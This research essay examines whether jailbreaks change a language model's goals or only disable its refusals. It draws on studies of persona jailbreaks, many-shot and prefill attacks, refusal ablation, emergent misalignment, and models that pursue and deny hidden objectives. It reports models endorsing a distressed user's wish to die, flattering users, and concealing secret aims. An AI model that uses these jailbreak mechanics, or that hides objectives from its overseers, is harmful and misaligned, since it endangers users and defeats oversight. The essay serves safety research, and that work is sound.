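Wang and colleagues suggest that the characters a model learns in pretraining include malicious ones. When the training data contain bad advice, strengthening a malicious character makes that advice more likely and so reduces the training loss. The model then also shows that character's other behaviour, including on subjects the data never mentioned.

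A hypothetical calculation shows why a general change of character might be easier to learn than a narrow habit. Suppose the model initially assigns a 0.1% probability to the adviser in the data being malicious. A careful adviser gives bad advice 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each bad example then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.01, or 50. After two examples, the odds are about 0.001 × 50², or 2.5, a probability of about 71%. Training adjusts a network gradually and needs far more data than this, but it also shifts the model toward malice as the explanation. In the experiments, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers appeared at higher proportions, 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

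No single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any misaligned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature, for example, led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. Schreiber and Goldstein prefer to describe the effect as an erosion of existing alignment, because models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. The result with the helpful-only model doesn't rule this out, because that model had still learned to act as a helpful assistant, even though it had no refusals to lose.

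Refusals are also somewhat hard to reconcile with the persona account. A malicious character should help a user commit a crime, yet the insecure-code models usually declined. Refusal may depend on a narrow cue in the request, as Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3, and work much the same way whichever character the model plays. Nobody has tested this in the insecure-code models.

### A two-way separation

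Loss of refusals and broad misalignment can each occur without the other, and broad misalignment can also appear in a model that had no refusals to begin with.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Harm nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated | Much less often | Not tested directly; most abilities intact, with some shifts in judgement |
| Trained to accept harmful requests | Much less often | No spread comparable to insecure-code models |
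| Helpful-only GPT-4o | Not trained to | 7% of answers, in a few narrow areas |
| Trained on insecure code | Usually | Broad in GPT-4o, inconsistent in open models |
| Helpful-only GPT-4o trained on bad advice | Not trained to | Broad |

This pattern is hard to explain if refusals and good conduct elsewhere depend on the same mechanism. It is easier to explain if a model's refusals and the character it enacts are largely separate, so that training or editing can change one without the other. The Llama model's moral judgements and the helpful-only model's suicide recommendations show that the separation is not complete.

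The way ablated models handle harmful tasks suggests that they are not trying to prevent harm. A model that had this aim but was unable to refuse could still add warnings, suggest something safer or give deliberately poor help. When Halloran asked ablated models to write jailbreaks against other models, their jailbreaks succeeded more often than those written by the original models in all 12 comparisons. Either ablation also removed any aim of preventing harm that the models had, or their refusals had never depended on such an aim.

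## Jailbreaks that change the model's persona

Ablation can remove a model's refusals while leaving most of its character unchanged. Some jailbreaks instead seem to give the model a new character to answer as. For example, a user might tell the model that it is a broker who sells inside information, and the model replies in the broker's voice. If the broker also has aims that the usual assistant lacks, the prompt has done more than disable refusals. These jailbreaks are therefore the best evidence that a prompt can change a model's goals.

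### Mapping a model's characters

Much of this evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 replies. One question, for example, was what it thought of people who take credit for others' work. A second model judged whether each reply fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over the replies that played a role, and did the same for 1,200 replies in the model's default character, the Assistant.

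They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. It was much the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters lay towards one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant sat almost at the consultants' end, whereas on the next most important directions it fell well inside the range of the roles. This led the researchers to define the Assistant Axis as

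a = mean(default Assistant) − mean(fully played roles)

which is a difference-in-means with the same questions on both sides, so that only the speaker changes.

Part of the axis exists before post-training creates the Assistant. When the researchers steered two base models along it and had them finish sentences about their own job, the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. Post-training, including safety training, may have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters that the model could already imitate.

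### Prompts and conversations that move a model

Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked about its origins, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues also tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt assigning a persona likely to answer it. The models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the question alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the harmful replies, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Mostly, the models gave harmless advice instead. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses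 before steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators afterwards. If steering had only restored refusals, the model would have declined to answer, so the axis seems to affect what the character recommends as well as whether it answers.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the method in 31 languages. In Qwen3-32B, steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of harmful help under a persona jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%, averaged over nine languages. The axis varied by language, with a cosine similarity to the English axis of 0.911 in Spanish and 0.378 in Swahili. In languages with less training data, the model's default state was also further from the English Assistant. A less firmly established Assistant might therefore explain part of the weakness that Ifebi and colleagues found in such languages, although the two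 studies used different models.

A model can also move along the axis without any jailbreak, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three chat models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. A model's place on the axis seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before.

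Drift sometimes led to harm that nobody had asked for. Llama gradually began to claim a special bond with a distressed user, and when the user spoke of leaving the world behind, it endorsed the idea. Qwen assured another user, whose family was worried, that they were not losing touch with reality. These replies could reflect a changed objective, but excessive agreeableness would explain them equally well, because both models were telling users what they already wanted to hear.

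Results from real coding sessions are less reassuring than those from simulated ones. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions and interrupted copies with unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. After one such session, 17 of 23 models sounded noticeably less like an assistant than they did after meaningless text of the same length, typically because they stated personal preferences. Among models tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed most and GPT-6 hardly changed. The change usually appeared early and did not grow. Its size depended heavily on which model judged the replies, and five judges disagreed even about the direction of the average effect across all sessions.

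A change in tone is also weak evidence of a change in goals, since a coding assistant that says it likes Python may still write the same code. The axis does not fully explain the change in tone. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B back towards the Assistant end of the axis, its answers did not return to normal. A short reminder that the model was an AI without preferences worked on nearly all the models, but the reminder itself supplied much of what the judge checked for.

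### Limiting movement along the axis

Steering pushes every activation, including those of a model that is already behaving normally. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model strays too far from the Assistant. With a scaled to length one, the rule is

h′ = h − a · min(h · a − τ, 0)

where h is an activation and τ is the lowest position on the axis that the rule allows. If τ is 5 and an activation's position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3a and moves the activation up to 5. If its position is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's average position and applied the rule in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

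Capping cut harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved the scores. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. Because the reduction is relative, a jailbreak that worked 65% to 88% of the time would still work about 26% to 35% of the time after a 60% cut.

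When the researchers replayed the conversations with vulnerable users, the capped models stayed supportive but encouraged contact with other people. This is good evidence that a model's position on the axis affects its behavior well beyond refusals. But it doesn't show that the axis represents a goal, because changing a model's tone or its readiness to agree could have the same effect.

The English minimum may not suit other languages. Yoo and colleagues found that the model's default state was below it in all 30 other languages, so capping would alter the model even when it was behaving as usual.

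### The axis and the refusal direction

Lu and colleagues do not compare their axis with the refusal direction, but *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) does so in two smaller models. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.118 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5-7B. The negative sign means moving towards the Assistant would, if anything, slightly lower the refusal signal at that layer. This fits the finding that such steering mostly changed the advice and produced few extra refusals. The two could still interact in later layers, though, and nobody appears to have made the comparison in the larger models Lu and colleagues studied.

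Zhong and Li also computed a direction for a "compliant persona". Adding it in Llama reduced refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%, and removing it two layers later brought them back to 85.9%. Removing a random direction instead had no effect. They conclude that persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed.

Their evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the figures. To find the direction, they contrasted prompts that demanded full answers with prompts that told the model to refuse or evade, so the difference between refusing and complying probably makes up a good deal of it. Their most striking result, a return to 96.8%, came from removing the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which undoes the edit. Under the compliant persona, 56% of Llama's replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and these were often incoherent. The compliant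 direction was also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, so a model can apparently become more compliant without moving far from the Assistant.

Other studies suggest that persona and refusal both contribute to the same jailbreak. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona direction, which a role-play wrapper adds, together cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-7B from 86% to 51%. On Falcon-Mamba, which is not a transformer, the attack succeeded 38% of the time when only refusal was strengthened, 79.5% when only the persona direction was suppressed, and 17.5% with both changes.

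Even a harmless persona can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, adding descriptions of ordinary personality traits. One attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time with no description and 58% with a conscientious personality. The same trait hardly affected two other attacks on that model, and some personalities made attacks fail more often. Without an attack, the models still refused every harmful request.

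In Llama-2-13B, the more a personality increased one attack's success, the further it tended to move activations along a refusal-related direction, with a correlation of 0.94. This correlation is partly circular because Park and colleagues had computed the direction by separating successful from failed attacks under the same personalities. The correlation was 0.61 for a new set of role prompts. Still, the finding shows how a jailbreak could weaken a model's refusal by changing its persona.

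### Whether the character has aims of its own

A persona prompt can shift a model's tone, self-description and conduct together, as one would expect if the new character had its own aims. The model's choices provide a more direct test. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave models a choice between two tasks and recorded which one they carried out. They assigned the tasks scores that best explained these choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from activations.

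The probe was trained only on the default Assistant. When Gemma-3-27B was partway through a harmful answer, the probe scored it 4.52 points below a harmless answer on the same topic. Under a prompt that gave the model an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful answer 1.15 points above the harmless one. A similar probe trained on a general-purpose summary of the text did not show this reversal, so the wording of the conversation is unlikely to explain the whole change. Steering the model along the probe's direction also changed which task it chose, both as the Assistant and under six other personas. The evil persona seems to rank tasks using some of the same mechanisms as the Assistant, but to rank harmful ones higher.

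This result comes closest to showing that a prompt can change a model's aims. However, the evil persona's scores had a correlation of only −0.15 with the Assistant's, so its preferences were mostly unrelated to the Assistant's, not opposite to them. The prompt also asked for an evil character, so a model following that instruction would choose evil tasks. Gilg and colleagues point out that steering could make the model choose against its persona prompt, so the direction represents more than obedience to that prompt. But the model was choosing between two tasks that a user had offered, which is much weaker evidence of changed aims than pursuing harm unprompted would be.

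Many persona jailbreaks don't ask the model to be evil. A model playing an information broker, for example, answers because answering customers is the broker's job. Lu and colleagues found that a model's distance from the Assistant persona was only moderately correlated (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a later harmful question. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant allows harmful behavior, but which character the model adopts also matters a great deal.

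Evidence also suggests that the Assistant persists when the model takes on a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-3-4B with sparse autoencoders. At three depths in the model, assigned roles shared 30, 44 and 24 of the selected features with the Assistant, while characters in stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. Strengthening certain early features made the Assistant reappear and comment on the role, even after the model had replied in character. A role may therefore be more a performance by the Assistant than a replacement for it. However, the roles were a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and a malicious character might retain less of the Assistant.

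The effect of a prompt can also wear off quickly. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play the insider-trading broker and then asked it a series of ordinary questions. Requests for explanations gradually moved it back to the Assistant's usual range, even though the jailbreak was still in the conversation. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but at that point it refused to help obtain a fake passport about half the time. If the prompt had given Qwen a new aim, it was not a standing aim in the usual sense, because a few requests for explanations weakened it this much.

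A prompt might change a model's aims even though it leaves the weights unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers caused broad misalignment, in up to 45.4% of answers, by adding a persona component to the activations of a model they had never fine-tuned. The same weights evidently allow very different conduct, and a prompt might bring out some of it for as long as it stays in the conversation.

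### Telling a persona shift from a failed refusal

A persona can weaken refusals, so measuring only the refusal signal during a persona jailbreak can't show whether the jailbreak disabled the model's refusals or changed its goals. To tell, researchers need to measure how the model behaves on requests it has no reason to refuse.

| Measurement after the jailbreak | Refusal has failed | New character, same aims | New character, new aims |
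|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the Assistant Axis during harmless tasks | Little change | Further from the Assistant | Probably further from the Assistant |
| Choice between a harmful and a harmless task | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful more often |
| Ordinary later requests | Usual help | Usual help in another voice | Some harm nobody requested |
| Restoring the refusal signal | Refuses, otherwise unchanged | Refuses in character | Refuses, but may still do harm elsewhere |

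No study here made all these measurements on the same jailbreak. Lu and colleagues came closest to the third row by putting a role prompt in one turn and a new question in the next, but every new question was harmful. Gilg and colleagues tested choices under persona prompts, but these were not jailbreaks written to extract a particular answer. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong evil-persona signal in replies to successful persona jailbreaks and almost none in replies to direct requests that failed. But it used a model already trained to have an evil character, and the two kinds of prompt differed in wording as well as outcome.

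The meaning of a direction may also change over a long conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) shows that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, apparently because the conversation has cued the model to take on a role. Steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A reading on the Assistant Axis may therefore mean something slightly different in the fifteenth turn than in the first, so researchers would need to check the model's behaviour as well.

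## Where a model's goals might reside

Qwen had the same weights when it answered questions as an insider-trading broker as when it answered as the Assistant. Whether the prompt gave it a new goal depends partly on what a goal would be in a language model. There are at least four accounts of this, and each describes a jailbreak differently.

| Account | Where the goals are | What a jailbreak does |
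|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | In the model's trained tendencies to act | Suspends one tendency, or reveals an exception to it |
| Persona | In the character the model enacts | Replaces the character, or spoils the model's portrayal of it |
| Hidden objective | In the network, beneath any character | Changes the performance and leaves the objective alone |
| Context | Nowhere permanent; the text supplies them | Supplies different text |

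On the dispositional account, a model's goal of avoiding harm consists of its tendencies to refuse to help burglars, warn users of dangers and write safe code. A developer who ablates the refusal direction removes part of that goal. A jailbreak prompt is a harder case because it leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt may keep the tendency to refuse from showing without removing it, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. Or the tendency may always have had an exception that nobody had found.

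The accounts can also be combined. A model might have a default character with fairly stable aims and still take many of its immediate aims from the conversation.

### The persona selection model

The most detailed version of the persona account is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. In this theory, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters but leaves open what kind of character "the Assistant" is. Each later training example serves as evidence, making characters who would give the Assistant's reply in that example more probable and others less so. This narrows the range of possible Assistants, and the text of each conversation narrows it further.

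One can write the idea as

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) P(y | c, x)

where x is the conversation so far, y is a reply, and the sum runs over characters c. A prompt can change P(c | x), the probability of each character, without changing any weights.

This would explain many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Suppose, for illustration, that after safety training the odds are 1 to 10,000 that the Assistant is a character who always complies rather than the usual one, who complies 1% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds by 100, so after three examples they are 100 to 1 in favour of the character who always complies. Real attacks use far more examples, but the calculation shows how a prompt could outweigh training for one conversation.

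Prefills work similarly in the theory, because once a reply has opened by agreeing, the most likely Assistant is one who is helping with the request. Adversarial suffixes are harder for the theory to explain, because a string of near-gibberish reveals nothing about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues suggest that these strings exploit bugs in the network, so that it still simulates the Assistant, but badly. They compare this to changing how a character in a story behaves by getting the author drunk. The comparison fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that a suffix drew attention heads away from the request. But it is hard to refute the theory with jailbreaks, because it can attribute them either to a change of character or to a bug.

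Its better evidence comes from how training generalises. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to slip security flaws into users' code also behaves maliciously in unrelated conversations. Inserting those flaws is evidence of a malicious Assistant. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since the Assistant is then following instructions. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

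Models also sometimes behave like characters from their training text in ways that no developer would have rewarded. When Marks and colleagues prefilled Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that Claude's training encouraged this goal. More plausibly, the model was completing a story about an AI with a secret. A prefill meant to reveal a hidden goal may therefore lead the model to make one up.

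Much of this evidence was known before the theory was written down, and the theory could also have explained some of the opposite results. For example, careless programmers write most insecure code, so a supporter of the theory might have expected training on it to produce a careless Assistant rather than a malicious one. The experiment with explicit requests is more persuasive, because the code stayed the same and only its implications about the Assistant changed.

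### Agency outside the persona

Under the theory, the Assistant need not explain everything a model does. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter article on the same work, discusses whether later training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and agency independent of its personas. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred results.

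Views vary on where a model's goals reside. At one extreme, the network resembles an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals. At the other extreme, the hidden-objective account, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and pursues its own ends.

The "router" view falls between these. It holds that the network has learned a simple rule for choosing characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although neither character lies. Refusal could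 work the same way, with the model switching to a cautious character when it detects harm. A jailbreak could then interfere with the switch without changing any of the characters.

When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue markers, it behaved much like a base model, treating the request as part of a computer file and continuing with formatting data. A network with a strong objective of its own might be expected to show it when not playing the Assistant, so this is one of several observations that count against the most extreme views.

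A coin-flip test suggests the opposite. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks they set, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's text. When heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning a mass poisoning, the model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. In many of the 50 versions they tried, it favoured the outcome that the Assistant would prefer, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Claude's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant isn't writing.

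The hidden-objective account of this is that the network has preferences of its own, which happen to match the Assistant's. But Marks and colleagues point out that training the Assistant might also have made its traits more likely in everything the network writes. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dumas mentions a third interpretation, in which Claude's persona steers the text towards the outcome it prefers. All three fit the figures, though the test does show that the model is no longer a neutral predictor of text.

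Refusal may lie partly outside the persona. Most features that researchers have found in finished models also exist in the base models, and in one study fewer than 1% were new. The new ones often concern behaviours such as refusal. Supporters of the operating-system view allow for lightweight additions such as a content filter. If refusal is partly such a filter, it makes sense that ablation can remove refusals without changing most other conduct, and that most refusals can survive when training on insecure code changes the persona.

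It is unclear how well the theory will apply to later models. A network can easily learn to be an assistant by reusing characters from pretraining, but networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level without any such characters. Marks and colleagues expect that goals outside the persona would have more opportunity to form with much more reinforcement learning, but they did not find the theory less useful as such training increased during 2025.

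### How stable a model's preferences are

The context account predicts that a model's preferences will change with its task. In Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then fitted a score μ and a spread σ to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y was

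P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. If x scores one point more than y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. A good fit means that one set of scores explains most of the choices.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

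Consistent choices are weaker evidence of a goal than they may seem, because a model could pick up a consistent ranking of outcomes from its training text without ever acting to bring any of them about. Answers to the open questions are slightly stronger evidence, but a model that names a painting to rescue still has not acted to rescue it.

The researchers varied the wording and language of their questions but not the task the model was doing when asked. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They asked five models to make the same choices among 50 outcomes, either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks (average rank correlation 0.96). But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, most often in comparisons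 involving human lives, animals and the model's own survival. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

The relative value of two outcomes varied more across the five tasks. For the median pair, the highest ratio of scores was 2.47 times the lowest. Random error explains some of this spread, since the highest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the lowest. A separate test on rankings of countries had better controls. In Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing how randomly the model chose its words.

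Trhlik and colleagues say they can't tell whether a new task changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted. A model writing a Reddit post might choose what a typical Reddit user would choose, as a human ghostwriter would. Their results are still hard to reconcile with a single fixed set of values that governs every choice. They are also hard to reconcile with a model that takes all its preferences from context, because the broad ranking held across every change of task.

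Researchers also disagree about whether preferences become more coherent with scale. Ajayi (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasons that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Even the most capable models often failed this kind of test, and more capable models didn't seem to be more coherent. A model can apparently have no circular preferences among a fixed set of outcomes and still respond inconsistently when someone adds more of what made an outcome attractive.

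Telling a model what to value has limited effect. *Mind the Gap* (2026) put each model's own stated ranking of 16 values in its system prompt to test whether the model's choices would match the ranking better. The match improved for a few small models but worsened for many others, and it worsened consistently for Claude models. Listing values in a prompt may be a poor way to change them, or it may confuse the model.

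A character seems to persist better when it is trained into a model than when a system prompt assigns it. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one that disguises harm as advice. They then told the models to stop role-playing and respond as their true selves. The prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models were more likely to stay in character. But a classifier judged this from the text of the replies, and a sarcastic tone is easier to recognise than a goal. In the paper's example, five versions of Llama trained as different characters all declined to help a user buy steroids, and their refusals differed mainly in wording.

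Different characters seem to share some of the model's internal mechanisms for preference. Gilg and colleagues applied their probe, trained on the Assistant's choices, to Gemma-3-27B under the evil persona. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the evil persona's preferences, although the Assistant's own preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the evil persona's. The probe had therefore learned something more general than the Assistant's preferences.

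If a single agent were behind all the characters, probes trained on several of them might find preferences that persist whichever character is active. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this. That is only modest evidence against the hidden-objective account, because an agent that played its characters faithfully would leave no such trace either. Characters may also share preference representations only in some models. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe trained on the Assistant almost entirely failed on a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and vice versa.

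### Experiments with known objectives

Nobody knows for certain what objectives an ordinary model has, if any, so it is hard to tell whether a prompt has changed them. Some researchers avoid this problem by giving a model an objective themselves.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) put the objective in the system prompt. They instructed GPT-4.1 to do an ordinary job, such as booking travel, while pursuing another aim, such as using only one expensive airline or sending the user's location to an outside address. They also instructed it to keep this aim confidential. Over tasks of 20 to 150 turns, the model achieved the hidden aim 45% to 100% of the time, depending on the task, and denied having it when asked afterwards. Even when the researchers used a prefill, inserting an earlier turn in which the model admitted to a secret objective, it revealed none of the details.

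They also trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes in short question-and-answer exchanges. The retrained model nearly always admitted to having a hidden objective and revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. But it achieved the objective about as often as before. A model can therefore become more open about an aim without pursuing it less, much as its refusals can change separately from its other conduct.

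An objective in a system prompt is an instruction. The experiment shows that an aim supplied in context can guide a model's behaviour over many steps, as the context account predicts, but not how a model would treat an aim it had acquired in training.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that behaved this way. The second group showed the behaviour when told that they were PRISM-4. This fits the persona account well, since the researchers had only described a character and the models then acted like it.

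The researchers next trained all the models not to confess. The behaviours persisted, but the same training included more examples of them, which makes this result less informative. An AI agent that could only chat with the models and set their system prompts identified the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time. Its success rate rose to 58.0% when a second model helped it write many passages for the target to complete as plain text, and to 51.6% with many prefills. Both methods worked much better on models trained from documents.

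Prefills were also among the most effective ways to elicit secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that had learned to use a secret, such as the user's gender, and to deny knowing it. Another effective method was to have the model write the user's next message. The rationale is that training may have taught only the Assistant to keep the secret, so the model can reveal it when writing as someone else.

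| Study | What the researchers gave the model | What prompts or prefills did |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An objective, in the system prompt | Exposed nothing; change not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | A behaviour, through training | Often exposed it; change not tested |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Secret knowledge, mostly through training | Exposed it; change not tested |
| Maiya and colleagues | A character, through training | Left it in place more often than with other methods |

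Of these experiments, the prefills most closely resemble a jailbreak, and they exposed what some models had learned to conceal. None of the first three studies checked whether the model then pursued its hidden aim any less. Only Maiya and colleagues tried to displace what they had trained into the model, and they measured its character more than its goals.

### Findings that fit several accounts

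Many results about refusal don't distinguish between the four accounts. Zhao and colleagues found that models trained to accept harmful requests still represent harm internally. This fits a lost tendency to refuse, a more permissive character, a hidden objective that never concerned harm, or a context that no longer calls for refusal. All four accounts also fit cases where models continue from a harmful prefill.

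Other results count against the view that avoiding harm is a single disposition. If it were, ablating refusal should weaken it everywhere, and training on insecure code should weaken refusals along with everything else, but neither happens reliably. Proponents of the dispositional account can treat refusal, honest advice and safe coding as separate dispositions, but the more they divide them, the less the account resembles one of *goals*, which are supposed to explain why a model's conduct in one situation predicts its conduct in another.

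The persona account is best at explaining emergent misalignment and the reversed preferences under the evil persona. It less easily explains why models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refuse harmful requests, unless refusal is partly a filter outside the character.

The context account fits Qwen's drift back towards the Assistant after a few ordinary questions, and the finding by Lu and colleagues that a user's latest message largely predicts the model's place on the Assistant Axis. But context alone doesn't explain why the default is the Assistant, why the broad order of preferences survives a change of task, or why a few thousand training examples can make a model harmful in conversations that contain no hint of harm. Training must leave something lasting in the model, even if it is only a set of habits for interpreting context.

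The hidden-objective account is compatible with nearly all of this, mainly because it predicts so little. A network with an unknown objective might play any of the Assistant, the broker or the evil character. So the account is hard to rule out, and the jailbreak results don't support it.

### From jailbreaks to the goals of more capable AI

People sometimes argue that since users can still jailbreak models, someone could redirect the goals of a much more capable AI in the same way. The argument needs at least four premises:

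1. Jailbreaks change a model's goals as well as its refusals.
2. An attacker can choose what the new goal will be.
3. The new goal lasts long enough to guide the model through other tasks.
4. A more capable AI would have goals of the same kind, equally open to prompts.

A failed refusal establishes none of these. It shows that a prompt got the model to answer a request, which is worrying if the answer is dangerous, but the user still supplied the aim. The best evidence for the first premise is instead the evil persona's reversed choices between tasks, although these came from a prompt that openly asked for an evil character.

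The hidden objectives in GPT-4.1 are more relevant to the second and third premises than any jailbreak is. The researchers wrote an aim of their choice into the system prompt, and the model pursued it for up to 150 turns. An attacker who controlled an AI agent's instructions might therefore redirect much of what it did. This conclusion is weaker than the original, because an assistant that takes its aims from instructions has only received new instructions. To redirect its goals in the stronger sense, the attacker would have to overcome an aim that the model would otherwise have pursued despite the new instructions. Aims from a prompt may also be fragile, as Qwen's broker persona was.

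Evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences and were less favourable to having them changed, which suggests that larger models might be harder to redirect. Trhlik and colleagues found that the strongest model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to its task, with significant shifts in 33% of comparisons, against 12% for the smallest Llama model. This sensitivity could make a model easier to redirect, or it could reflect a better understanding of what each task requires.

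The premise also depends on which account is true. If context supplies a model's goals, and still does in more capable systems, an attacker may be able to redirect them easily. If goals belong to a persona, an attacker would have to displace a character that developers are trying to make more stable. And if a future AI had an objective beneath its persona, a jailbreak might change everything the AI said without changing that objective.

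### Whether refusal failing means that goals are safe

The opposite argument is that jailbreaks only break refusal, so they can't change a model's real goals. This assumes that the model has an objective separate from refusal, that the objective survived the jailbreak, and that other attacks would also fail to change it.

Researchers have not shown the first two for any current model. The studies that found refusal failing mostly measured refusal, harm signals and general abilities. An objective could have changed, or never existed, without affecting those results. In cases where an aim of preventing harm could have shown up without refusal, it didn't. For example, Halloran's ablated models wrote more effective jailbreaks than the originals.

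The third assumption conflicts with evidence that people can change more than refusals. Training on bad advice makes some models broadly harmful. Steering can also change what a model chooses. When Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to Gemma-3-27B's activations on the text of one task and subtracted it on the other, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. The same direction could also override refusals of harmful requests, so preference and refusal are not fully separate in that model. The method didn't have this effect on the larger Qwen model, and it requires access to activations, which ordinary users don't have. Even so, training, steering or a different prompt may change a goal that one kind of jailbreak doesn't.

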